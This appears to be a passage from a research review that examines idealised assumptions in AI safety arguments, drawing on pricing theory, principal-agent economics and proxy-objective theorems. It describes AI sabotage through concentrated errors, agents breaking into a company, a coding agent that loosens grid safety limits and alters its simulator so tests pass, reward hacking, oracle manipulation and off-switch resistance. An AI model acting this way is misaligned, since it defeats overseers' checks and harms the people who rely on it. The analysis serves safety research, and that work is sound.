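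The safety case allows for errors in its last two claims. If the reward signal leaves an error rate of ε′, the regret bound becomes a constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is again the cost of one decision. With a million decisions, ρ and k equal to 1 and an error rate of 1%, this gives 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000. More retraining makes the first part negligible on average, but the second part stays at 0.01 per decision. The setting has to be able to absorb that loss indefinitely.

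Buhl and colleagues make the cautious assumption that every error is the most harmful one available, then ask whether the agent could make enough errors to succeed at sabotage. Suppose a research paper takes 1,000 actions and successful sabotage takes at least 10 bad ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent makes about one bad action per paper, well short of 10. At 2%, it makes about 20, so sabotage can't be ruled out.

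This calculation is valid only if the error rate holds within each run. If 0.1% were only an average over 1,000 runs, the agent could concentrate all 1,000 errors in one run. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent errors from accumulating between runs, but copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, like the agents in the button test.

The claim also assumes that the datacentre is secure. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Lechner and colleagues cite the incident as showing how hard it is in practice to keep AI systems acting in people's interests.

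*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system. Retraining during use partly answers this criticism, but the sketch still concentrates on one system in one setting.

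Buhl and colleagues do not think their argument is strong with current techniques. Its last two claims would also fail in a high-stakes setting, because retraining comes too late to prevent a disastrous first error. They suggest holding debates about possible actions before the system takes any, which could lower the error rate but would not rule out a disastrous action.

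## Economics: pricing against a buyer who does not look ahead

In pricing theory, researchers first proved a result for myopic buyers and then spent about two decades working out what happens when buyers look ahead. In each of T rounds, a seller posts a price for the same good, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer's value, v, is the most it would pay, a fixed number between 0 and 1. The seller does not know v and can learn about it only from the buyer's answers. The seller's regret is Tv minus its revenue, because a seller who knew v could charge almost exactly v in every round.

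A myopic buyer accepts whenever the price is below their value v. Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton proved the first regret bounds for such buyers in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, the paper started research on learning from posted prices. In their model, the seller has an unlimited supply of an item, such as a song, and each customer wants at most one copy. Myopia is a safe assumption here because a customer who buys only once gains nothing by influencing later prices, even if every customer has the same value.

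### The cautious search

Binary search, the obvious way to find v, tries the middle of the possible range and discards half of it after each answer. As Paes Leme and Schneider (2018) explain in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, the seller loses only the difference if the price is slightly below v, but loses the whole sale if it is slightly above. Binary search risks both errors equally, and its regret can grow in proportion to log T.

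Kleinberg and Leighton's search approaches the buyer's value v from below. If the seller knows that v lies in an interval of width Δ, it starts at the bottom and raises the price in steps of Δ². When the buyer refuses, v must lie within the last step, so the interval is now only Δ² wide. The seller then repeats the search with steps of Δ⁴.

Suppose v is 0.8. The buyer accepts 0.5 and then 0.75, which leaves an interval of width 1/4, so the next step is 1/16. The buyer refuses 0.8125, so the seller raises the price from 0.75 in steps of 1/256, and the buyer accepts twelve times before refusing 0.8008. The seller then uses steps of 1/65,536.

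Each stage costs the seller at most about 2. A stage has at most 1/Δ acceptances, each losing at most Δ, so together they lose at most 1, and the single refusal loses at most 1 more. The width falls from 1/4 to 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and then about one four-billionth, so the number of stages grows only as log log T. Once the width is below 1/T, the seller charges the bottom of the interval from then on and loses at most 1 more in total. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) uses the same search and a similar argument for a market with several buyers. Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no method has a better rate.

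With v = 0.8 and a million rounds, the buyer refuses ten times under binary search, which has a regret of about 9, and four times under the cautious search, which has a regret of about 4.5. Over a trillion rounds, the buyer would refuse twenty times under binary search and five times under the cautious search.

The problem is much harder if customers' values vary at random. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) cites Kleinberg and Leighton's proof that in that case no method can keep regret over T rounds below the order of √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds.

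### A buyer who comes back

Whether myopia is a realistic assumption depends on the market. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) gives eBay as an example where it is plausible, because most people take part in only a few auctions there. It is less plausible in online advertising, where a few intermediaries buy space for many companies and deal with the same seller billions of times a day.

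Economists make a similar assumption in models of reputation, where a long-lived firm serves a succession of customers who each buy once. These customers respond only to the quality they expect today, so economists can focus on the firm's long-term incentives. The assumption is again doubtful if the customers return.

To see what a returning buyer might do, suppose again that v is 0.8 and the first price is 0.5. If the buyer accepts, the seller charges 0.75 from then on. If the buyer refuses, the seller charges 0.25. A buyer with discount factor γ compares

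accept: 0.3 + 0.05γ/(1 − γ)

refuse: 0.55γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing gives up 0.3 now and gains 0.5 in every later round, so it is better when 0.5γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 0.3, that is, when γ exceeds 0.375. At γ = 0.9, accepting is worth 0.75 and refusing 4.95. Over 1,000 rounds, refusing raises the seller's regret from about 50 to about 550. With only one later round, γ would have to exceed 0.6, because the buyer would benefit from the lower price only once.

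Ordinary regret does not reveal this loss. It compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned given the answers the buyer actually gave. If the buyer refuses everything above 0.1, the best fixed price is 0.1, and a seller who learns to charge 0.1 appears to have done well. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) says such a guarantee "seems fairly useless" and instead uses strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the seller would have earned from a truthful buyer. By this measure, the seller loses about 0.7 per round. The regret bounds given below for returning buyers all use strategic regret.

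### When the seller can still learn

Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its pricing method and keeps to it, and that the buyer then chooses its best response. They also assume that the buyer discounts the future while the seller does not. They think this is realistic in advertising, since a company promoting a film has little use for an advertisement that appears long after the release.

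Their measure of the buyer's patience is its horizon,

T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T − 1)

which is close to 1/(1 − γ) when T is large. Their method for a fixed value starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a small percentage after every refusal. After the first acceptance, the price never changes again. A buyer who holds out for one more round gets a slightly lower price for ever, but loses the chance to buy now.

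With 10,000 rounds, the method lowers the price by about 1% each time the buyer refuses. A buyer with v = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 holds out until the price is about 0.73, and the seller's regret is roughly 750 out of a possible 8,000. At γ = 0.99, the buyer holds out until the price is about 0.40, and the regret is about 4,000. In general, the regret is at most of order T_γ√T, so the guarantee is useful only if the buyer's horizon T_γ is short compared with √T, which is 100 here.

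Some discounting is necessary for any method. Amin and colleagues prove that, whatever the seller does, there is a buyer against whom its regret is at least T_γ/12. The proof turns the repeated game into a single sale:

1. The seller asks the buyer to name a value.
2. It simulates how an optimal buyer with that value would play the repeated game.
3. It picks one simulated round at random, giving each round a weight in proportion to the buyer's discounting, and applies that round's price and answer to the real sale.

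The buyer can't gain by naming a false value, because doing so amounts to playing the repeated game with another buyer's strategy. If the repeated method had very low regret, the single sale would collect nearly the full value from every buyer. That is impossible, because a buyer with a high value would then do better to name a low one.

The minimum regret rises steadily with the buyer's patience. For a million rounds it is:

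| Discount factor γ | Buyer's horizon T_γ | Least possible regret in the worst case (T_γ/12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 830 |
| 0.999999 | 632,000 | 53,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 83,000 |

The seller can still learn v, the most a fully patient buyer would pay. If it draws every price at random, regardless of the buyer's answers, the buyer has no reason to lie and the answers soon reveal v. But the seller cannot profit from knowing v, because if it announces a method that uses the answers to set later prices, the buyer again has a reason to mislead it. Amin and colleagues note that economists had already reached a similar conclusion for sellers who know how buyers' values are distributed. Such a seller gains nothing by basing prices on past purchases if the buyer is not myopic and can respond strategically.

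### Making refusals expensive

A method that only lowers its price until the first acceptance is slow even with a truthful buyer. If the steps are small, the seller must wait through many refusals, and if they are large, the accepted price may be well below v. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) prove in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that every such method has regret of at least order √T for some truthful buyer.

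They therefore return to faster searches like Kleinberg and Leighton's, and add a penalty for refusing. The seller repeats a refused price until the buyer has refused it r times, then lowers it. In the example with a first price of 0.5, a buyer with γ = 0.9 would still gain by refusing 18 times to bring the price down to 0.25. If the seller requires 19 refusals, the buyer does better to accept at once. At γ = 0.99, the seller would have to require 234 refusals. The penalty also loses the seller sales when the buyer is honest, because a price above v then produces no sale for r rounds.

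Later methods based on this idea nearly eliminate the seller's losses from the buyer's patience. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) summarises the results for a single buyer with a fixed value. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the best possible regret is of order log log T, as it is for a myopic buyer, but at γ = 1 regret is linear in T. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) shows that even a method that never lowers its price can achieve the log log T rate, under mild assumptions about discounting.

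These results describe only how regret grows as T increases with γ fixed. Patience also multiplies the regret, by a factor of about T_γ log T_γ in the best of these methods. As the table shows, a buyer with γ = 0.999999 is nearly as damaging over a million rounds as one that does not discount at all.

### Reacting late

In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022), the seller reacts slowly to the buyer's answers, which makes the buyer behave almost myopically. The seller cannot set the buyer's discount factor the way MONA's designers set γ in training, but it can control how soon an answer affects its prices.

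Suppose an answer has no effect on the price until D rounds later, and no round is worth more than 1 to the buyer. Then a buyer with discount factor γ never gives up more than

ε = γ^D/(1 − γ)

in any round for the sake of later ones.

For the proof, suppose the buyer's plan gives up more than ε in round t. The buyer could instead choose its best action in that round. The next D − 1 prices would be the same, so it could answer them as before. The change could cost it something only from round t + D onwards. Seen from round t, everything the buyer could lose there is worth at most

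γ^D + γ^(D + 1) + γ^(D + 2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

This is less than what the buyer gains in round t, so the original plan was not its best one.

With γ = 0.9 and D = 50, ε is about 0.05. A buyer with v = 0.8 will then accept any price below about 0.75. It may still lie when the price is between 0.75 and 0.85, because lying there loses it at most about 0.05 in that round. At γ = 0.99, the same delay gives an ε of about 60, which guarantees nothing because no round is worth more than 1 to the buyer. A delay of 1,000 rounds brings ε down to about 0.004.

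The bound covers every possible pricing method, so a shorter delay is often enough. In the example with a first price of 0.5, refusing costs the buyer 0.3 and can lower later prices by 0.5. At γ = 0.9, a delay of 27 rounds makes refusal unprofitable, while the general bound is 34 rounds.

The bound also depends on the most a round can be worth. In the two-action example, a large enough later reward could tempt an agent with any γ above zero. Here a later round can be worth at most 1, so its discounted value shrinks towards zero as the delay grows. If one round could be worth 100, ε would be 100 times as large, and keeping it at 0.05 with γ = 0.9 would take a delay of 94 rounds instead of 51. If the seller cannot limit what a round is worth, no delay is long enough to keep ε at 0.05.

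### The cost of delay

The simplest way to build in a delay is to run D separate copies of a learning method and use them in turn. Each copy then receives the buyer's response to its last price before it sets another. But every copy has to learn v separately, so the total regret can be up to D times as large.

Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this cost by choosing better prices for the waiting time. Their seller tests one price, then switches to a price the buyer is sure to accept until it can safely use the answer. The seller also allows for small lies. If the interval for v has width w, the seller sets the delay so that the buyer will not sacrifice more than w/4 to lie, and leaves a margin of w/4 when narrowing the interval. Each answer then shrinks the interval by a quarter instead of by half.

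A buyer with v = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 accepts the first three test prices, which are 0.5, 0.625 and about 0.72. Buying at the fourth, about 0.79, would gain the buyer only 0.01, so it may refuse in the hope of lower prices later. If it refuses, the seller lowers the top of the interval only to about 0.89, so the interval still contains v.

The early waiting periods are expensive. The seller knows so little at first that its only safe price is zero, and it gives the good away in all but two of the first 79 rounds. As the interval narrows, the safe price gets closer to v and waiting costs less. The losses shrink quickly enough that the total regret is at most of order

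log T + T_γ log T_γ

The buyer's patience therefore adds to the regret from learning instead of multiplying it. When the buyer's horizon is at least log T, this bound is lower than that of the best earlier method. For a buyer with a short horizon, the earlier method is still better, because its regret grows only as log log T. If the buyer's value varies at random from round to round, a similar method has a regret of about √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

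These bounds assume the seller knows γ. If it does not, it can run several searches in parallel with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine their results. The regret then rises to about log T × (T_γ + log T), again ignoring smaller factors. The buyer must also believe the seller will wait. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that holds back the answers for D rounds. Without this, a buyer who suspects the seller will react sooner has a reason to lie again.

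The argument applies whenever one party commits to a policy and another responds. In security games, for example, a defender divides guards among several targets and learns from the attacker's choice. A patient attacker might pass up the best target to mislead the defender, but delaying the defender's response limits how much the attacker will sacrifice to do this.

Whether the delay is practical depends on how fast the market changes. To keep ε at 0.05, the delay has to be several times the buyer's horizon, and the multiple rises slowly as the horizon grows. Suppose an advertising platform holds a billion auctions a day with the same buyer. If the buyer looks ahead about a million auctions, the platform needs a delay of about 17 million auctions, or 24 minutes. If the buyer looks ahead a full day, the platform needs a delay of about 24 days, and the buyer's value may change in that time.

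## Economics: principal-agent models and their transfer to AI

Most jobs include work that nobody can measure, so an employer can tie pay to only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that paying for the measured part can then be worse than paying a flat wage. Its example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

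Economists had earlier explained weak incentives by risk. Pay that depends on a noisy measure varies for reasons outside the agent's control, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for bearing that risk. But this did not explain why fixed wages are so common even where good measures exist.

### Paying for one task out of two

Suppose an agent divides 10 hours between two tasks, spending x hours on the first and y hours on the second, and the principal can measure only x. The work is worth √(xy) to her, so she needs some of each. The agent has no preference between the tasks. If she pays him even a penny an hour for the first task, he spends all 10 hours on it, and the work is worth √(10 × 0) = 0. If she pays a flat wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his time and will follow her instructions. She asks for 5 hours of each, and the work is worth √(5 × 5) = 5.

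Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version for a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail. They assume he will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, that he cares only about his total effort, and that the job is worthless if he ignores detail completely. If the owner then pays a bonus for punctuality, he ignores detail, and if the owner penalises punctuality, he makes no effort to finish on time. Under a fixed wage, he is willing to divide his effort however the owner asks, so a fixed wage is the best linear contract. The result holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

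### Loosening the assumptions

The penny has such a drastic effect because the agent is perfectly indifferent between the tasks. Suppose instead that he dislikes an uneven day and counts it as a loss of 0.1(x − 5)². A bonus of 0.2 an hour then moves him only to x = 6, and the value falls from 5 to 4.9. Moving him to x = 10 takes a bonus of 1 an hour. A small bonus therefore does little harm, though any bonus does some in this example, because it shifts hours between the tasks without adding any.

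A more general formula covers an agent who does some unmeasured work without being paid for it. If the principal can measure x perfectly, the best rate of pay for it is

B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of slightly more measured and unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. With B₁ and B₂ both equal to 1, the best rate is 1 if the tasks don't interfere with each other (k = 0), 0.5 if k is a half, and nothing if k is 1. If doing one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the best rate rises above 1. Noise in the measurement brings the rate closer to zero. The flat wage is therefore a special case, but the case for weaker incentives survives whenever measured work displaces valuable unmeasured work.

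The model also restricts pay to a linear function of measured performance and has the agent choose his effort once instead of adjusting it as results come in. Holmstrom and Milgrom had justified these simplifications in earlier work by proving that when the agent can adjust his effort continuously as he watches his results accumulate, the best contract is linear and leads him to keep his effort constant. They consider the model most suitable for pay over a short period, such as a month or a quarter.

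Some evidence from real firms fits the theory. In the American fast-food industry of the time, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. Franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value, so strong rewards for current sales are less likely to make them neglect it. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. The model explains these patterns after the fact, which is weaker support than a successful prediction.

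Employers can also change the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that with two identical workers who put in different amounts of effort, the employer should give one all the easily measured tasks and the other all the hard-to-measure ones. Strong incentives for the first worker then can't draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. Employers can't divide tasks this way when they are inseparable, such as working fast and working carefully on the same item. Employers can also forbid competing activities, and the model implies more such rules where performance is hard to measure.

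### Incomplete contracts and the missing vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee everything, drafting is expensive and courts cannot verify some facts. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons, so the paper treats misspecified rewards as a permanent problem and not just the result of poor engineering.

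Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward depends only on boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around it. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, so she knows that if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. Their paper proposes this as a research direction and does not say how to build such a system. The vase example is also a reason to be cautious about evidence from human workplaces. Implied terms may limit the damage employees do under badly written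 contracts, and an AI system may lack those terms.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that optimises an incomplete objective. The human cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective, the proxy, includes only J of them, where J < L. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on shared resources. The robot keeps changing the world until its proxy score reaches its maximum or, if there is no maximum, raises the score without limit.

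The multitask example has the same structure, with two valued attributes, x and y, a shared budget of 10 hours, and a proxy that includes only x. By Theorem 1, if the robot's changes converge to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose these start at 3 each, with diversity and well-being at 6.4 each.

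| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes things better, because revenue and quality were too low. After the second row it makes things worse, although its proxy score is still rising.

The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. First, for any level of true value, however low, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, the lower bound on some omitted attribute must be low enough.

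The proof starts with the set of all possible states whose true value is at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the robot can beat that score by cutting an omitted attribute further. Every state with a higher score has a true value below u, and a robot that optimises completely will eventually reach such a state.

For example, let the human's utility be −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that each attribute matters more as it becomes scarcer, and let x + y be at most 0. Both attributes start at 0, where utility is −2. A robot told to raise x takes each unit from y. After five units utility is about −148, and after ten it is about −22,000. If y could not fall below −5, utility would fall no further than −148. If the human's utility were x + y, no amount of trading would change it, and the compactness condition would fail. The theorem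 therefore depends on how people value the omitted attributes as well as on the omission.

### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then look for changes to the model that make the robot useful. One is to require it to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any increase in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real improvement. However, the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and perhaps unknown set of attributes, and it might have little left to do. In the recommendation example, revenue and quality are already equal at 3, so the system could not improve anything if diversity and well-being were frozen.

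Another change is to let the human replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because a robot might sacrifice a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The best guaranteed result therefore comes from switching it off immediately.

The guarantee improves if the robot never wastes resources. The human can then choose a proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of the shared resource. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and quality, the scarcest attributes. If the designers check the system each time these two rise by 1, they see the true value increase until all four attributes reach 5, and then they stop. If both rise from 3 to 7 before the first check, the true value has already fallen from 18.8 to 16. The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough for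 people to respond. It must also let them change its objective, which is the problem the off-switch game addresses.

Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. At each check, the human asks the robot to trade off the most and least valuable attributes at the margin and to leave the rest alone. In the example, the robot could first balance revenue against well-being at 5 each, then do the same for quality and diversity. But this works only if the robot satisfies both sets of assumptions and the human knows which attribute matters most at each point.

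### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. Their agent knows its environment completely and finds the policy that maximises this score. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the environment.

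One definition counts a result as catastrophic if its expected value to the designer is below a threshold set between the expected values of two cases. In the first, a humanoid robot acts at random and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a randomly chosen goal and might rearrange the whole world to achieve it.

In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Random changes to the code would probably never have got past review. The designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list.

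Theorem 1 puts a lower limit on the information that the objective must contain about the designer's real preferences. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose each possible outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe and, separately, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being attainable. The objective ranks the outcomes, and the agent brings about the highest-ranked one that it can attain. If the designer wants at least an even chance that this outcome is safe, the objective must contain at least

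(1/p) × D

bits of information, where p is the chance that an outcome is attainable and D is the number of bits needed to raise the chance of safety from 0.001 to 0.5. Here D is about 4, so the designer needs about 4 million bits.

To see why, suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the top-ranked outcome in a typical group has to be safe about half the time. Information about one group is no help with the others, so the designer has to supply about 4 bits for each group, or about 4 million bits in total.

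Four million bits is only half a megabyte, a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic because they argue that real cases involve far larger numbers. Specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case most are unattainable. These figures are rough guesses and don't come from the theorem.

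The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome says nothing about the value of any other, which is unrealistic because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. A second theorem therefore lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. The relevant p is then the chance that the agent can attain at least one outcome in a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, which would leave the requirement about as large as before. If each group instead contained 1,000 outcomes that were attainable independently, p would rise to about 1 in 1,000 and the requirement would fall to about 4,000 bits. The strength of the result therefore depends on how often similar outcomes are attainable together, which nobody has established.

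The theorem does not cover objectives that score actions directly. MONA's approval reward seems to be one of these, because the overseer scores each action without waiting to see what follows.

### Less capability, better results

Another theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, shows that limiting the agent can make even a poor objective useful. They penalise the agent for departing from a harmless baseline policy, and a number λ (lambda) sets how strongly it pursues its objective despite the penalty. However little information the designer can supply, some objective and some λ above zero give a better result than the baseline. The theorem requires only that the baseline mixes policies that differ in quality.

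Suppose the baseline picks at random from a million plans. About half are mediocre (true value 0.4, proxy score 0), about half are good (true value 0.6, proxy score 1), and one is disastrous (true value −1, proxy score 10). Under the theorem's penalty, the agent multiplies each plan's baseline probability by e raised to λ times its proxy score, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Pressure (λ) | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average true value |
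|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

A moderate λ makes good plans more likely while the disastrous one stays rare. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, the disastrous plan comes to dominate, and the proxy score can't be used to detect this because it rises throughout. Goldilocks' Law shows that a helpful λ exists but not how to find it. Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning or stop training early.

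### How much depends on a perfect optimiser

All three negative results are most extreme when the agent optimises perfectly. In the multitask example, an agent who shifted only 3 of his 5 hours away from task y would still produce a value of √(8 × 2) = 4, and the value reaches zero only when he shifts all 5. In the recommendation example, the system does harm as soon as it passes the second row, but does the most harm only if it continues to the end. The catastrophe theorem needs an agent that can find the single best-scoring attainable outcome, and Goldilocks' Law shows what can happen when the agent falls short of this.

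Perfect optimisation is therefore a critical assumption for the claim that the result will be disastrous, but not for the claim that the proxy and the real goal eventually diverge. A theorist who drops the assumption has to say how the agent is imperfect, because different imperfections have different effects. A weaker agent may stop while it is still useful, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a wasteful agent can be worse than an efficient one.

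Actual AI systems fit the assumption only loosely. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and freeze the model, so a system in use does not explicitly optimise its training objective. They leave open when such a system would behave as if it did. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to help, but have not proved when it would.

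### Hanson's challenge

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have not found flawed objectives to be more dangerous when more capable people pursue them. One might expect them to have noticed such a pattern if it held for agents in general. Hanson was responding to Paul Christiano's scenario in which AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or a low number of complaints, and people gradually lose control of society.

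In economics, agency rents are what an agent earns beyond the minimum needed to hire it, because others cannot see everything it knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that losses from rents and failures grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. An agent who produces twice as much would then also lose the principal twice as much, but the principal would still gain overall. Research has linked agency problems to hidden information, noisy results, impatience and coordination among agents, but according to Hanson it "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Most models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict modest losses.

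His example is a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers. He doubts that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and he holds that anyone who thinks AI is radically different must argue for that view.

Christiano replied that his scenario does not need unusually high agency rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence and later use it against people's interests. The main loss would then happen outside the relationship that the models describe. Wei Dai questioned whether AI systems would earn even ordinary rents, since competition between agents might eliminate them. Defenders of the scenario accepted that AI systems might or might not earn such rents, depending on competition and other details.

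Other critics answered Hanson by examining the models. The models' conclusions are brittle, because a small change in the assumptions about information or effort can completely change the best contract. Agents who are cleverer than their principals are also rare in this literature. A search that included interviews with contract theorists found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which excludes the possibility that an AI system will think of a harmful action that nobody foresaw.

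Hanson answered that one can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it mattered greatly. Some economists told his critics that models of it teach little because their conclusions follow almost immediately from their assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

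In the multitask example, the agent is perfectly rational and exploits any bonus completely, yet the principal still gets a value of 5 because she knows that task y exists and foresees what a bonus would do to it. If she had overlooked y, she would have paid for x and got nothing. The modest losses in such models therefore depend on the principal's foresight as well as on the agent's rationality. Perfect rationality here means only that the agent chooses the best of a set of options that the principal also knows. Hanson is right that the literature contains no finding that intelligence makes agents dangerous, but models that assume this shared knowledge could hardly have produced one.

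This does not show that the danger is real. Whether designers will overlook a disastrous action depends on the designers and the AI systems, and is only an assumption in an agency model. The young monarch is a better test than most of the models, because the child really does understand less than the advisers. But laws, customs and rival advisers also protect the child, and it is uncertain whether anything comparable would restrain a very capable AI system.

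A related objection, from Stuart Armstrong, is that the models depend on courts being able to enforce agreements, which they may not be able to do with advanced AI. One answer is that designers would set an AI system's motives directly instead of signing an agreement with it, so they wouldn't need courts. That answer works only if training reliably produces the intended motives.

### Applying agency theory to AI agents

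Some researchers have begun to apply principal-agent theory directly to AI systems. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a simple online shopping task, and described the work in a comment on Hanson's essay. Both models sometimes overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 responded more to changes in what information each party had, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. These models are now old, and one shopping task is weak evidence about more capable systems.

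*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to systems in which one AI agent delegates work to others. The supervising agent cannot see everything the other agents have read, all of their reasoning or how their networks reach decisions. If the other agents also have goals of their own, the system meets both conditions for an agency problem, hidden information and conflicting interests. The paper suggests using mechanism design, the branch of economics that chooses rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result.

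Its main illustration is a mine owner who cannot see how hard a worker digs. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one-third to two-thirds; otherwise the find is worth $500. With a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find is just enough to make hard work worth the worker's while, and it raises the expected profit to about $1,433.

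The owner can calculate this bonus because she knows the worker wants money and dislikes digging. A designer who suspects an AI agent has hidden goals doesn't know what the agent would accept as payment or how much would be enough. Computing time might work as payment for some systems, but an agent with harmful aims could use it to pursue those aims. Better monitoring and tests that reveal an agent's goals seem easier to transfer to AI, because the designer doesn't have to offer the agent anything. The multitask model still applies to both methods, since an agent that learns which actions the supervisor checks has a reason to neglect the rest.

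## What the cases share and how to judge an assumption

Each case so far has an idealised assumption, a result that depends on it, and some evidence about what happens when the assumption fails. The table compares the cases. A gradual loss grows with the size of the departure from the assumption, while an abrupt loss appears all at once.

| Case | Idealised assumption | Result | When the assumption is weakened | Loss |
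|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action example | The agent has γ = 0 | It never tampers to gain a later reward | It tampers once γ exceeds c/g | Abrupt |
| BoMAI | The room is sealed, and dangerous world-models need more memory than the true one | The agent eventually has no use for outside power | A leak makes outside power useful within the episode | Abrupt |
| MONA | Approval ignores what happens after the action | Training gives no incentive for multi-step reward hacking | Approval based on a later decision brought the hack back | Abrupt in the loan task |
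| Myopic training | No outer loop selects among learners | A simple learner trained at γ = 0 acts short-sightedly | Far-sighted behaviour became more common in larger populations | Gradual |
| Forecasting | The forecast does not affect the event | Honesty earns the best expected score | The possible error grows with the forecast's influence | Gradual |
| Counterfactual oracle | The oracle values only the current question | It gains nothing by manipulating readers | Manipulation can pay once later questions count | Abrupt |
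| Off-switch game | The human never misjudges the action | An uncertain robot defers | The incentive to defer shrinks, then reverses | Gradual, then abrupt |
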